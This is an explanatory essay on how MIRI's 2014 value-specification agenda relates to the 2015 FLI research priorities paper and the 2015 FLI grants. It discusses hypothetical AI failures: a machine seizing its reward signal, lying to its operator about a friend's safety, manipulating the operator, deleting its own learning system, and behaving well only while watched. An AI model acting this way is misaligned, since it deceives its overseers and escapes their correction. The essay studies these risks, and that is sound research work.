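# How MIRI's value specification problem became value learning in the 2015 AI research priorities

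## The two research programmes and the terms they used

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence (AI) in which a machine acquires its goal from data about people, such as their choices or behaviour, instead of from a formula that a programmer wrote. It is one answer to the broader problem of value specification, which is how to give a machine a goal that captures what people want. The problem becomes more serious as machines become more capable, because they also get better at achieving goals that someone specified wrongly.

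Two papers presented the problem to researchers within weeks of each other. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), here called the 2014 agenda, lists open problems for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of machines more intelligent than people. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), here called the 2015 priorities paper, was written for the AI field as a whole. It discusses human values in one paragraph, among questions about jobs, law, weapons and reliable software. The first method it offers for learning those values is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goal from its behaviour. The 2014 agenda had already named this technique.

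### The people and organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's own account, he realised within about three years that matching the goals of a smarter-than-human machine to human values would be a problem, and the institute turned most of its research to it. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that reviewed MIRI's work, describes a slower change. It understood that for several years the institute mostly wrote for the public, tried to influence intellectuals and co-hosted a conference called the Singularity Summit. The institute made technical research its main business only in 2013, the year it took its present name. The two accounts are compatible if the early research was largely essays and argument. On that reading, MIRI had discussed the problem for over ten years before its 2014 agenda,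 but had treated it mainly as mathematics for less than two years.

Nate Soares wrote the agenda with his colleague Benja Fallenstein. He had attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, while working at Google, and by June 2015 he was running the institute.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a separate nonprofit whose president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It held the conference where the priorities paper was developed, then gave grants for the kind of research the paper described.

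Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the priorities paper standing within computer science. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard AI textbook. Daniel Dewey, the paper's remaining author, was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had already published on how a machine might learn what to value.

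### The basic terms

An agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A very simple example is a thermostat that reads a room's temperature and switches the boiler on or off.

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes, so that an agent can compare options even when it is unsure how they will turn out. For example, a traveller might prefer a train that always runs to one that is an hour faster but often cancelled. She behaves as if being stranded had a number low enough to outweigh the hour she would usually save.

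A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and the agent's task is to make the total large over time. In a supermarket loyalty scheme, for example, a shopper earns one point for each pound spent and tries to collect as many points as possible. Reinforcement learning means finding out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, as when someone plays a video game without reading the instructions and learns which moves raise the score.

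Utility and reward are closely related, and many writers use the words interchangeably. Soares and Fallenstein distinguished them because they wanted a way to score what happens in the world itself. If the reward depends only on what reaches the agent's sensors, a capable agent can raise it by tampering with the sensors, and the world that the designers cared about need not improve.

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the observer instead starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A passenger who notices that her taxi driver always takes the river road, though it is longer, may conclude that he minds traffic lights more than distance. She has seen some of his trips but does not know his whole plan. *Learning from humans*, in the online magazine The Gradient, points out that this is the common situation with data from human experts.

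Preference learning infers a ranking or a score from comparisons or choices. An optician does this by repeatedly asking whether the letters look clearer through one lens or the other. The optician needs only the answers, but a passenger who infers a taxi driver's goals from his route also has to assume something about how well he pursues them, because she would be misled if he took the river road out of habit.

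MIRI also used the word "aligned", which has since spread through the field, to describe a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. The definition requires both reliability and good goals, and most of MIRI's agenda concerns reliability.

### Two lines of work before 2014

MIRI's interest in values came out of an argument Yudkowsky made in a series of essays. In "Value is Fragile", a 2009 blog post, he argued that a future shaped by goals that omit even one part of human value could be worth almost nothing to us. In "Complex Value Systems" (2011), he put the case to an academic audience. If he is right, writing the values out by hand is close to hopeless, because the list would have to be complete.

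In "Learning What to Value" (2011), Dewey argued that an agent built to maximise reward would pursue the reward itself, whatever its makers had meant the reward to stand for. He proposed instead an agent that begins with many candidate utility functions and adjusts the weight it gives each one as evidence comes in. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, then devoted a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) to how to get values into a machine, and the book introduced the subject to a much larger public. Soares and Fallenstein cited Yudkowsky's 2011 paper for the claim that people's intentions are vague and depend on context, and Bostrom's book for the need to build agents that learn what to value.

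This body of work consisted of argument and formal sketches. Nobody in it had an algorithm that learned a human value from data.

Russell's research programme had algorithms, though they were developed for other purposes. At a conference on learning theory in 1998, he posed the question that became inverse reinforcement learning (IRL): given an agent's behaviour, what reward is it pursuing? The reward functions of people and animals can't be observed directly, so a scientist who wants to model them has to guess. Two years later, Russell returned to the question with Andrew Ng, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which gave two reasons for wanting an answer.

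One motivation for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) was scientific, to discover what a natural system is optimising. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) point to the examples of foraging bees and singing birds. A bee may be trading nectar against flight length, wind and the danger of being eaten, rather than simply maximising nectar as a biologist might assume. No one can tell in advance how much weight the bee gives each factor, but IRL offered a way to estimate those weights from its observed flights.

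The other reason was engineering. In apprenticeship learning, a machine could acquire a skill by watching an expert. This would help with skills such as driving, which many people do well but most would struggle to define in a formula. The machine could copy the expert's movements, but these may fail as soon as the road or the car changes. The reward function behind the movements should still apply, because it describes what the driver is trying to achieve and lets the machine work out new movements.

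Neither reason concerns the safety of powerful machines. A biologist needs only a reward function that predicts the bee's behaviour, and a roboticist needs only one that produces competent driving on roads much like those in the data. Yudkowsky's problem requires a function that remains acceptable when a system far more capable than the people it learned from applies it in situations that none of them has met. A method can satisfy the biologist and the roboticist and still fall well short of this requirement. Ng and Russell also reported at the outset that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well.

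### The documents in order

MIRI released the agenda on 23 December 2014. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) describes the three challenges the agenda addresses: building an agent that reliably pursues its goals, formally specifying beneficial goals, and making sure the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes. Six supporting papers cover the separate topics in detail.

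MIRI's agenda originally called its section on human values "The Value Learning Problem". The heading became "Value Specification" when MIRI revised the agenda and renamed it *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, partly to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning, that it was starting in 2016. MIRI had posed the question as one of specification and answered it with learning from the start, so the move from specification to learning did not originate with Russell and his co-authors.

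The conference followed within two weeks. From 2 to 5 January 2015, FLI brought AI researchers from universities and companies to San Juan, Puerto Rico, together with economists, lawyers and ethicists. It was the institute's first conference (Galef, 2015, *AI Conference*), and it aimed to find research directions that would increase the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. The organisers admitted no media and allowed nobody to share another person's remarks without permission (Future of Life Institute, 2015, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*). People may have spoken more frankly as a result, but there is little public evidence of who persuaded whom, so any account of influence must rely on the documents.

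An open letter came out of the meeting that same month, with the draft of the priorities paper attached. The letter, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), has the same title as the paper. The short, mildly worded text recommends research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, and does not mention superintelligence or value learning. Over 8,000 people had signed it by the time the paper appeared in print. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who are leading figures in machine learning, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and five MIRI staff members, among them Yudkowsky and Soares. Because the letter is so general, a signature is weak evidence of what the signer thought about any single paragraph in the attached draft.

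On 29 January 2015 MIRI released "The Value Learning Problem", a report by Soares on the values part of the agenda and the last of the six supporting papers. MIRI announced it in *New report*. The release came after the Puerto Rico conference, but Soares had written the report earlier. In a mid-2015 post, on the same page as MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*, he recalled that MIRI compiled the six papers in preparation for the conference and that the priorities document cites the agenda extensively. The reference list of the priorities paper supports his account. It includes both the agenda and "The Value Learning Problem", and dates the latter 2014, which suggests that Russell and his co-authors worked from a copy already in circulation.

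FLI also produced a much longer companion, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (the FLI survey), to give potential grant applicants ideas. The survey acknowledges Russell, Dewey and Tegmark for the priorities document and Soares and MIRI for the agenda, so it came after both. It also came before FLI announced its awards in the summer of 2015, since it was meant for potential applicants. In March 2015 FLI published a guest post about the agenda on its website, titled *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*. The final version of the priorities paper appeared in December 2015 in *AI Magazine*, the magazine of the main American association for AI research.

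### Verification, validity, security and control

Russell and his co-authors sorted the technical work into four kinds, according to the way in which a system might fail.

- **Verification** is proving that a system has certain formally stated properties: "Did I build the system right?"
- **Validity** is making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does not still behave in unwanted ways: "Did I build the right system?"
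- **Security** is preventing deliberate manipulation by people with no authority over the system.
- **Control** is keeping meaningful human control once the system is running: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

Engineers already used most of these terms for ordinary software. The paper uses each heading twice, once for near-future systems and once for very capable systems later.

Human values fall under validity because a proof about a machine cannot show that its requirements are the right ones. The proof shows only that the machine's behaviour will satisfy certain requirements if the environment satisfies certain assumptions. The result can still be bad if the real environment breaks the assumptions or if someone chose the wrong requirements. Russell and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a robot vacuum cleaner. If its task is to clean up as much dirt as possible,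 and it can empty its own container, it will endlessly dump the dirt and clean it up again. This fully meets the requirement, but the designer should have asked for a clean floor.

Further proof would not catch a mistake in the requirement itself. To prove that a requirement is right, an engineer would need a separate formal definition of "beneficial" to compare it with, and no such definition exists. If a vacuum cleaner is built to the wrong requirement, somebody notices the dirt and rewrites the requirement. For a system that acts with great power across many domains, Russell and his co-authors thought it might not be practical to state people's preferences explicitly at all, so they turned to machines that learn values while they run.

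The four long-term headings also divided up MIRI's agenda. Reasoning about systems that modify themselves went under verification. Corrigibility, the property of a system that does not resist correction or shutdown, went under control. Values, which had been one of MIRI's three main challenges, went under validity, along with decision theory and the question of how learned concepts carry over to new situations. The paper covers near-term moral questions, such as how a self-driving car should weigh a small risk of injury against a near-certain material cost, in its section on law and ethics. However, its discussion of validity includes the point that engineers still have to decide what good behaviour means in each domain.

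## What the 2014 and 2015 documents say about human values

Soares and Fallenstein chose six research topics for MIRI's agenda, and only one of them was how to give a machine good goals. That topic fills less than two of the agenda's roughly twelve pages. They devoted four of the other topics to building an agent that reliably pursues any goal at all, because they saw more questions there that researchers could start on at once. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) makes the argument about values at greater length and supplies most of its examples.

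### Why MIRI wanted machines to learn their goals

Both MIRI documents start from a superintelligent machine whose task is to cure cancer. Even if the goal included a safeguard, such as destroying the cancer cells without harming the patient, it would not rule out stealing resources, filling the countryside with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people for experiments. The machine has only its goal to guide it, whereas a human scientist would avoid these actions without being told because she knows a great deal about what other people will and won't accept.

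MIRI argues that a machine clever enough to cure cancer could work out what its makers meant and still not care about it. It compares this to people's attitude to contraception. In a loose sense, natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasant so that people would reproduce, but learning this has not made people feel that contraceptives are wrong. The builders of a machine therefore have to get it both to know what people want and to act on that knowledge.

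The analogy to natural selection shows that an agent can understand a purpose without being motivated to pursue it. We can't use it to estimate how often this would happen in a machine trained on human intentions, because natural selection did not involve teaching organisms what they were selected for.

The makers could instead try to write down their whole intention. Soares and Fallenstein called this "implausible if not impossible", even for simple tasks, because intentions are vague and depend on context. Soares tested the idea on two short goals that other researchers had proposed. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, had suggested that a machine would become curious and creative if it looked for observations that seem unpredictable at first but that it can quickly learn to compress. Soares pointed out that the machine could easily score well without discovering anything.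 It could build a device that encrypts very regular data, watch the scrambled output for a long time, and then look at the key, which would suddenly make the data easy to compress.

The other goal came from the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who proposed in 2001 that engineers train a simple system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. A more intelligent machine would then act to maximise the happiness that system recognised. Soares expected such a machine to make huge numbers of animatronic figures that imitate happy people just well enough to trigger the recogniser. Hibbard had acknowledged the flaw by 2012.

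Soares explained the problem using three properties of happy-looking objects: their number, their size and the moral worth of each. In ordinary life the three go together, because almost everything that looks happy is a person, up to about two metres tall, who matters morally. Hibbard's goal depends only on the number. A figure half as tall needs roughly an eighth as much material, so a machine with a limited supply can make about eight times as many. The machine therefore scores highest by making the figures as small as the recogniser will accept, even though a tiny figure that only mimics a smile has little or no moral worth.

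Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, had made this point in general terms on 14 November 2014, less than six weeks before MIRI released its agenda, and Soares quoted him. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. It does this because the objective gives no weight to the remaining variables, so the system will accept any change in them for the smallest gain elsewhere. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. Russell likened this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Russell claimed only that this happens "often", and a later post, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, raises the possibility that the missing variables behave differently when a task needs only ordinary values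 of the others.

Adding exceptions to the goal does not solve the problem. If the designers require real humans, the machine might drug them. If the designers then forbid drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains directly. Each rule prevents one way of getting a high count, but the machine still seeks the highest count and uses the easiest method left. Bostrom calls this kind of outcome, where a machine satisfies a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, perverse instantiation.

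Soares then drew on Yudkowsky's thesis that human value is fragile and complex, with no simple principle behind it. In Soares's example, too little respect for freedom could by itself destroy nearly all the value of an outcome. He assumed this thesis without defending it, but his argument depends on it, because an incomplete list of values might be good enough if a moderately wrong goal led only to a moderately worse future. Russell's remark does not show that value is fragile, because he described how a missing variable can end up at an extreme but not how much of the total value would be lost as a result.

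### Problems with learning from labelled examples

Engineers can train a system to pick out cats in a video, even though nobody can write a rule that does it. MIRI hoped that training might work for values too. In Soares's sketch, a machine builds a causal model of the world, predicts the outcome of each action it could take, rates the outcomes and chooses the action whose outcome rates highest. The ratings change as people supply examples of good and bad outcomes. MIRI called this inductive value learning, where induction means drawing a general rule from particular cases.

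A machine may learn the wrong rule from its examples. Soares repeated an old parable about a system trained to spot tanks hidden in woods. It did very well on the test pictures but badly on new ones, because all the pictures with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and all the others on a sunny one, so it had learned to tell dark pictures from bright ones. In the same way, a machine shown many examples of happy people and suffering people might learn that happy-looking human-shaped things are good. Smiling animatronics would again count as good under that rule, and most people would not think to include a picture of one labeled "worthless" in the data.

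More examples help only with the gaps somebody has thought of. MIRI therefore wanted a machine that could find the dimensions its data left undecided and ask its operators about them. MIRI called this task ambiguity identification. The queries would resemble earlier examples but differ on the undecided point. For instance, the machine might describe a happy-looking figure with no brain and ask whether it counts.

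It is hard for a machine to ask its questions in the right order. Soares imagined one that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about height above sea level. The programmers have long since lost interest by the time it asks whether the happy-looking things need brains. To a person, brains obviously matter more than wind, but the data alone do not show this. Almost any set of examples leaves countless details undecided, so a machine that can list them is of little use without some idea of which ones people would care about. Soares suggested studying how humans learn concepts from very few examples.

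Even if a machine learns the right goal, the goal may stop working when the machine changes its model of the world. Soares's example is a machine that makes diamond. Its programmers think of matter as atoms, so they label outcomes by the number of carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. They also write a tool that finds the atoms in the machine's model. Later the machine develops a better physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool looks for atoms as basic objects and finds none. The machine concludes that no likely future contains diamond, so it has no reason to prefer one to another. It then acts on the very small chance that its new physics is wrong and that basic carbon atoms exist somewhere.

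A physicist would say that what everybody had called carbon is an atom with six protons in its nucleus. MIRI wanted a machine to be able to make that connection itself, and called this problem ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things that a model treats as existing. De Blanc had pointed out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) that when a machine replaces the model in which somebody stated its goal, the goal may have no clear meaning in the new model. Diamond is an easy case because chemistry defines it exactly, but happiness and freedom have no such definition.

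The machine might also remove the part of itself that learns. Suppose it currently rates a world full of animatronics highly, and can predict that more training data would lower that rating. A future with more training data would then contain fewer animatronics, which the machine currently rates as worse, so it has a reason to remove its learning system if it can. Soares thought protected sections of code would be hard to trust once a machine could model and modify itself. He wanted a design that gives a low rating to actions like removing the learning system, and reported that no complete proposal existed.

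### Problems with learning from the operator

A machine that already knows a lot about people could work out that they care more about brains than about breezes. Soares considered a system that builds a model of its operator, extracts the operator's preferences from the model and acts on them. Programmers call this design "do what I mean". Soares and Fallenstein called inverse reinforcement learning, the closest existing technique, "a good start" but said that many questions remained open.

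Soares illustrates his main objection to the technique with a story about an operator whose friend has to go into hiding. The machine can take the friend to safety, or it can leave the friend somewhere dangerous and use the resources it saves to make the operator's life more comfortable. Either way, it reports that the friend is safe, and the operator believes it. Judged by what the operator observes, the betrayal is the better outcome, because the news is the same and life is more comfortable. Almost anyone who knew the facts would prefer that the friend be safe. People's preferences are about what happens to the friend, and a reward function defined on observations can't express that.

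This objection applies to some versions of the technique more than others. In the basic setting that Ng and Russell studied in 2000, reward depends on the state of the world and the observed agent always knows which state it is in, so what it sees always matches what is true. The story shows what happens when an engineer applies the method to people, who can be wrong about the world and can be deceived by a machine.

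MIRI also wanted the operator's preferences to remain recoverable each time the machine's model of her improved, a task the agenda lists as operator modelling. At first the machine might represent her simply as a reward function. Later it might represent her as a changeable creature made of cells, and the cells as made of atoms.

A machine that learns from its operator can also influence her. It may be easier for the machine to change her so that she wants something simple than to achieve what she wants now. Soares saw no easy rule that would prevent this. The designers can't forbid all influence on her, because even a harmless question affects her in some way.

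The last group of problems concerns questions that the operators can't answer. People might want a machine to do what they would want if they knew more and had longer to think. Bostrom had suggested asking the machine to work out what conclusions they would reach, and MIRI classed the topic as normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about what one ought to do. Soares worried about a powerful search for moral arguments that people would find convincing. In daily life, an argument that persuades careful and sceptical people is often valid, but this may not hold when a superintelligence searches vast numbers of arguments for the most persuasive. It might find one that causes a religious conversion or a mental breakdown.

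Asking people to label arguments as valid or invalid would not solve this. They have to hear an argument to judge it, and hearing an invalid but extremely persuasive one will lead them to label it valid. The same difficulty applies to asking a superintelligence for a paper on consciousness that readers will find convincing. Of all the problems in the two documents, this one seems the hardest to fix with more data.

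If a superintelligent machine does exactly what a small group wants, that group may control everyone else's future. Soares therefore wanted the machine to act in the interests of all humanity, and perhaps of all beings capable of thought. He left open how it should settle conflicts between people, and whether children, animals, future people and past people count. He described these as philosophical questions on which it was hard to make progress.

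Soares did not expect testing to catch the failures. If the designers overlooked a dimension of value when they chose the training data, they will probably overlook it when they write the tests. A machine that knows its operators are watching may also behave well until they release it.

### What Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote

The long-term discussion of validity in the priorities paper has three main parts, and values come last. Russell and colleagues begin with machine learning. They ask how a machine's learned human concepts will carry over to radically new situations, and where they might fail to. If a machine could learn some concepts reliably, designers might use them to define tasks and limits. Russell and colleagues note that researchers had done little work on this topic. Their question covers the animatronics, since "happy person" is one such concept, but they do not connect it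 with values.

The 2015 priorities also cover the foundations of reasoning. They include several of the topics that make up most of MIRI's agenda, such as how an agent should reason when it is part of the world it is reasoning about, and cite MIRI's papers on them.

Russell and colleagues use the law to show why stating human preferences explicitly "may not be practical" for powerful agents. A programmer who wanted a machine to respect the law might try to write a utility function that covers all of it. Even a literal version is far beyond what anyone can do, and it would not work well, because legislators assume that people will interpret their rules flexibly and case by case.

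MIRI's documents contain no example like this legal one. The law is the most thorough attempt people have made to write down how others should behave, and it still depends on judges. Readers can accept this without believing anything about superintelligence, so the example suits its audience.

Training by reward raises a different problem. The priorities paper predicts an effect like Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. A capable agent may manipulate its reward signal or take direct control of it. Soares and Fallenstein had given the same warning in the part of the agenda on models of the world. They also argued, as the priorities paper does not, that punishing an agent for such attempts would only teach it to deceive its programmers until it was strong enough to succeed.

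Russell and his co-authors then list several ways for a machine to learn values instead:

- Inverse reinforcement learning comes first, as something that "may offer a viable approach". The citations are to Russell's 1998 paper and his 2000 paper with Ng.
- Other methods could make different assumptions about how the observed person thinks. The citation is to work by Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani on preference learning.
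- Designers could take inspiration from the way humans acquire ethical values. The authors do not name a method or cite anyone for this.
- More capable systems might be able to use methods that demand more knowledge from the machine. For these the authors refer readers to Bostrom's review of ways to specify goals indirectly, which include asking what people would want after further reflection.

Read literally, "may offer a viable approach" is no more confident than "a good start". The technique is more prominent in the priorities paper because of where it appears. The agenda gives it one sentence near the end of the discussion of values, after describing ambiguity, false generalisation and changing models. The priorities paper presents it as the first answer to the problem and omits the story of the abandoned friend.

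### Comparison of the claims

The table sorts MIRI's claims by what became of them in the priorities paper. "Kept" means the claim appears with about the same force. "Weakened" means it appears with less force or less content. "Moved" means a related point appears under a topic other than values.

| MIRI's claim | Status | What Russell and colleagues included | What the FLI survey included |
|---|---|---|---|
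| Nobody can write out human intentions in full | Weakened | Doing so "may not be practical" in broad domains | The same wording |
| A goal that omits side effects invites harmful shortcuts (cancer cure) | Moved | The robot vacuum cleaner, under near-term validity | The vacuum cleaner, and perverse instantiation by name |
| Understanding an intention is not the same as sharing it (contraception) | Absent | Nothing | A question about whether intelligence and goals are linked |
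| Failure on one dimension can destroy most of the value (fragility) | Absent | Nothing | A remark on the complexity of values |
| Examples can teach the wrong concept (animatronics) | Moved | A question about how learned concepts generalise | The same question |
| A goal can lose its meaning when the machine's model changes (diamond) | Moved | A call, under verification, for a theory linking specifications to the physical world | Ontological crises, with a new example |
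| The machine should find gaps in its data and ask about them (wind and brains) | Absent | Nothing | Nothing |
| A capable agent may seize its reward signal | Kept | The same claim | The same claim |
| Inverse reinforcement learning is a useful beginning | Kept | The first method on the list | The same list |
| Preferences are about the world, not observations (friend) | Absent | Nothing | Nothing |
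| The machine needs a realistic model of its operator | Weakened | A clause on different models of how people think | The same clause |
| The machine may manipulate its operator | Absent | Nothing | Manipulation, as a way for a confined machine to escape |
| The machine may remove its own learning system | Moved | Corrigibility, under control | Corrigibility, and questions about stable goals |
| Working out what people would want on reflection is risky (moral arguments) | Weakened | A reference to Bostrom, without the risk | The same reference |
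| A few people could gain enormous power, so it matters whose interests count | Absent | Nothing on who controls very capable AI | A question about whose values to preserve and who decides |

Some of these labels are judgement calls. For example, the diamond problem could count as absent because the priorities paper does not describe it. But the paper's passage on agents that are part of their own environment cites the MIRI paper that discusses the problem in detail.

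The claims that the priorities paper kept are mostly about a machine and its objective, and an engineer could recognise them in existing software. Several of the claims it left out concern how a machine deals with the people who teach it. The machine has to ask them the right questions, tell them the truth and not change what they want. A reader who knew only the priorities paper could easily think of value learning as an estimation problem, in which people supply the data and the machine finds the best fit.

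### Evidence against a simple story of loss

MIRI used both "value specification" and "value learning" as names for its problem, so the difference in name between the two programmes doesn't show that three better-connected authors diluted a hard problem MIRI had posed. When the agenda's section on values got its new heading, Soares and Fallenstein left the text below almost unchanged, and the name "value learning problem" still appears there. The sentence on inverse reinforcement learning is the same in both editions. The main change is in the closing remarks on ethics, where the original goal of agents that serve all humanity, or perhaps all sentient life, became agents that act in other people's "common interest". In the revision, the concern for animals and sentient machines is in a footnote near the start.

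When space was short, MIRI also left out most of the problems it had identified. The post that FLI published in March 2015 under Soares's name gives value learning two sentences, which call specifying broad human preferences directly "impractical", close to the wording in the priorities paper. Fragility, ambiguity, changing models and the abandoned friend do not appear. Since MIRI left these points out of a summary of its own problem, the same omissions by other authors are poor evidence that they rejected them.

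Russell and his co-authors knew where the longer argument was. They cite both MIRI documents when they state that aligning a powerful system's values with ours is difficult. They thank Luke Muehlhauser, who was MIRI's executive director, for feedback. They also thank Hibbard, whose proposal was the source of MIRI's animatronics example. A reader could follow the citations to every example the paragraph leaves out, though many would not have.

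FLI's survey repeats the January paragraph on values and adds pages of questions, which cover several of the missing problems. It illustrates an ontological crisis with a machine whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. The machine begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then reaches a complete scientific understanding of people and finds that there are no souls. The survey warns that a goal such as making human life as meaningful as possible could fail in the same way. The soul example is harder than the diamond maker example because a nucleus with six protons is a natural replacement for a carbon atom, but the new science may contain nothing that could replace a soul.

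The survey is more direct than either MIRI document about whose values count. FLI asks which values a machine should preserve, given how much people around the world disagree, and who should decide this and when. It also considers a machine that balances several ethical systems and might choose an outcome that one system rates very highly but most of the others rate poorly or can't evaluate well. FLI treats this as a likely sign of perverse instantiation and suggests preferring outcomes nearer the middle.

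The survey adds some problems that MIRI had not raised in its discussion of values. Machines that learn ethics from people may be hard to inspect, may misread context and may fit their examples too closely. Designers could test them in simulated worlds, but values such as love and courage are complicated, so a simple simulation would leave out much of what matters. A rich enough simulation might contain beings that the tests could harm. FLI's survey was for potential grant applicants, so these problems reached researchers who were looking for projects. The survey also leaves out ambiguity identification and the abandoned friend, the two omissions most likely to be real losses.

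Russell had already published the remark about unconstrained variables, which is the core of the animatronics example. In an essay for the online magazine Edge, he proposed giving a machine very broad initial assumptions about what humans might value and making it averse to risk. Before any serious action, it would talk with people at length and explore their literature and history to find out what they want. The proposal has the same aim as MIRI's ambiguity identification, but Russell does not say how the machine would know to ask about brains before wind.

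Russell's slides on FLI's website list the obvious difficulties. Humans are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and their values differ between individuals and cultures. The slides also propose studying how much people could lose, depending on the machine's intelligence and the error in its estimate of their values. This is close to the question of how fragile value is. The first question in Quanta Magazine's March 2015 interview with him, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, was about his view that the field should aim for AI that is "provably aligned" with human values.

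Russell and MIRI seem to have disagreed about how hard the problem was. In the Edge essay, Russell wrote that learning human values did not look intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works. He also thought that companies would have strong economic reasons to solve the problem as machines moved into human surroundings. His slides cite the vast record of human behaviour and of people's attitudes to it. MIRI, by contrast, chose topics that it thought ordinary AI research might never solve. More evidence about people would help with the animatronics example, and perhaps with the wind and brains examples. It would help less with the contraception problem, which is about whether the machine would act on the values it learned, or with the moral arguments, where the search makes the evidence unreliable.

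### Changes between the January and December versions

The description of inverse reinforcement learning changed in the eleven months between the January draft and the December article. In the draft, the machine infers the preferences of an actor that it assumes to be "a reinforcement learner itself". In the article, it observes the behaviour of a "rational or nearly rational actor".

The January wording is a claim about the person's mind, that she learns from rewards. The December wording requires only that her behaviour be close to the best for some goal. It is clearer to readers from other fields, and "nearly" allows for mistakes. However, it still assumes that the mistakes are small, which is hard to reconcile with the irrational and weak-willed people in Russell's slides. It also doesn't address the case of the operator with the abandoned friend, who may be perfectly rational and still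 prefer the wrong outcome because the machine has lied to her.

January's draft also used the term "preference learning". By December the term was no longer in the paragraph and appeared only in the title of the cited paper. In the example about the law, the January version says that legislators rely on flexible, case-by-case application. The December version adds a clause saying that the humans who apply the law presumably already have background values that a machine may lack. This makes the example more like MIRI's cancer cure example, where the trouble also comes from what people take for granted and leave unsaid.

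The documents show what Russell and his co-authors had read, what they changed and what a reader would have learned, but not why the authors left something out. A missing example may reflect disagreement, lack of space, a guess about the audience or a decision that the citation was enough. The paper's list of examples is explicitly not exhaustive, so any one omission means little. Even the prominence of Russell's own technique has an innocent explanation, since it was an existing method for the task and MIRI had named it too.

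The paper's conclusion gives a little more evidence about the authors' awareness of their audience. The January draft ends with the hope that AI will be robust, beneficial and "aligned with human interests", the phrase in the title of MIRI's agenda. The December article replaces those words with a reply to critics who had called the research agenda "anti-AI", a description the authors "vigorously contest".

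## Which of the problems found researchers and money

In early 2015, FLI invited researchers to apply for grants and attached the priorities paper to its call for proposals. Applicants could read there that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) might be a viable way to learn human values. The list of winners is a good place to look for signs that this suggestion influenced researchers.

The call did not mention IRL. In the full text, included in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, FLI asked for work on verification, validity, security and control, as well as on law, economics, policy and education. It expected about half the money to go to computer science and gave priority to research that would keep AI beneficial even if it became far more capable.

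### The 2015 grants

FLI's co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna reported in *AI Risk Why and How* that about 300 teams applied for a total of roughly $100 million. On 1 July FLI announced 37 winners: 32 research projects, one research centre and four projects for conferences and education. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, put the planned total at about $7 million, from the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of this. FLI later recorded a total of $6.5 million for the round.

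Two of the awards clearly funded work on inferring people's preferences from their behavior. FLI recommended $342,727 for Russell's project, *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*. It also recommended $227,212 for "Inferring Human Values" by Owain Evans, a researcher at Oxford, as Kumar reported in *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (2016). Together these come to just under 9% of the $6.5 million.

Fallenstein, at MIRI, was to get $250,000 for a project with the same title as Soares and Fallenstein's agenda. Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, was to get $50,000 for *Counterfactual Human Oversight*. The largest award, $1.5 million, was for an AI policy centre under Bostrom, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. It was more than two and a half times the awards to Russell and Evans combined.

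The grant amounts are only a rough guide to what the reviewers thought important. Open Philanthropy noted that some applicants were concerned about a decision to lower the average grant so that FLI could fund more projects. By a fairly generous reading of the published summaries, 13 of the 37 projects dealt with human values or with something close to one of MIRI's problems about them.

| Problem | Lead researchers | Proposed work |
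|---|---|---|
| Inferring preferences from behaviour | Stuart Russell, Owain Evans | Methods that allow for people's limited reasoning and inconsistency |
| Inferring what a user means | Long Ouyang | Software that works out a programmer's intention from a few examples |
| Predicting an overseer's decisions | Paul Christiano | A machine that acts as its operator would have acted if involved |
| Learning moral concepts | Kaj Sotala | Tests of whether neural networks can learn concepts as people do |
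| Building in moral judgement | Vincent Conitzer, Francesca Rossi, Daniel Weld | Ways to represent rights, promises, social norms and ethical principles |
| Not knowing which morality is right | Adrian Weller | AI agents that police other AI agents |
| Recognising unfamiliar situations | Thomas Dietterich, Percy Liang, Brian Ziebart | Systems that notice when their training no longer applies |
| Ontology identification | Benja Fallenstein | First steps towards a formal statement of the problem |

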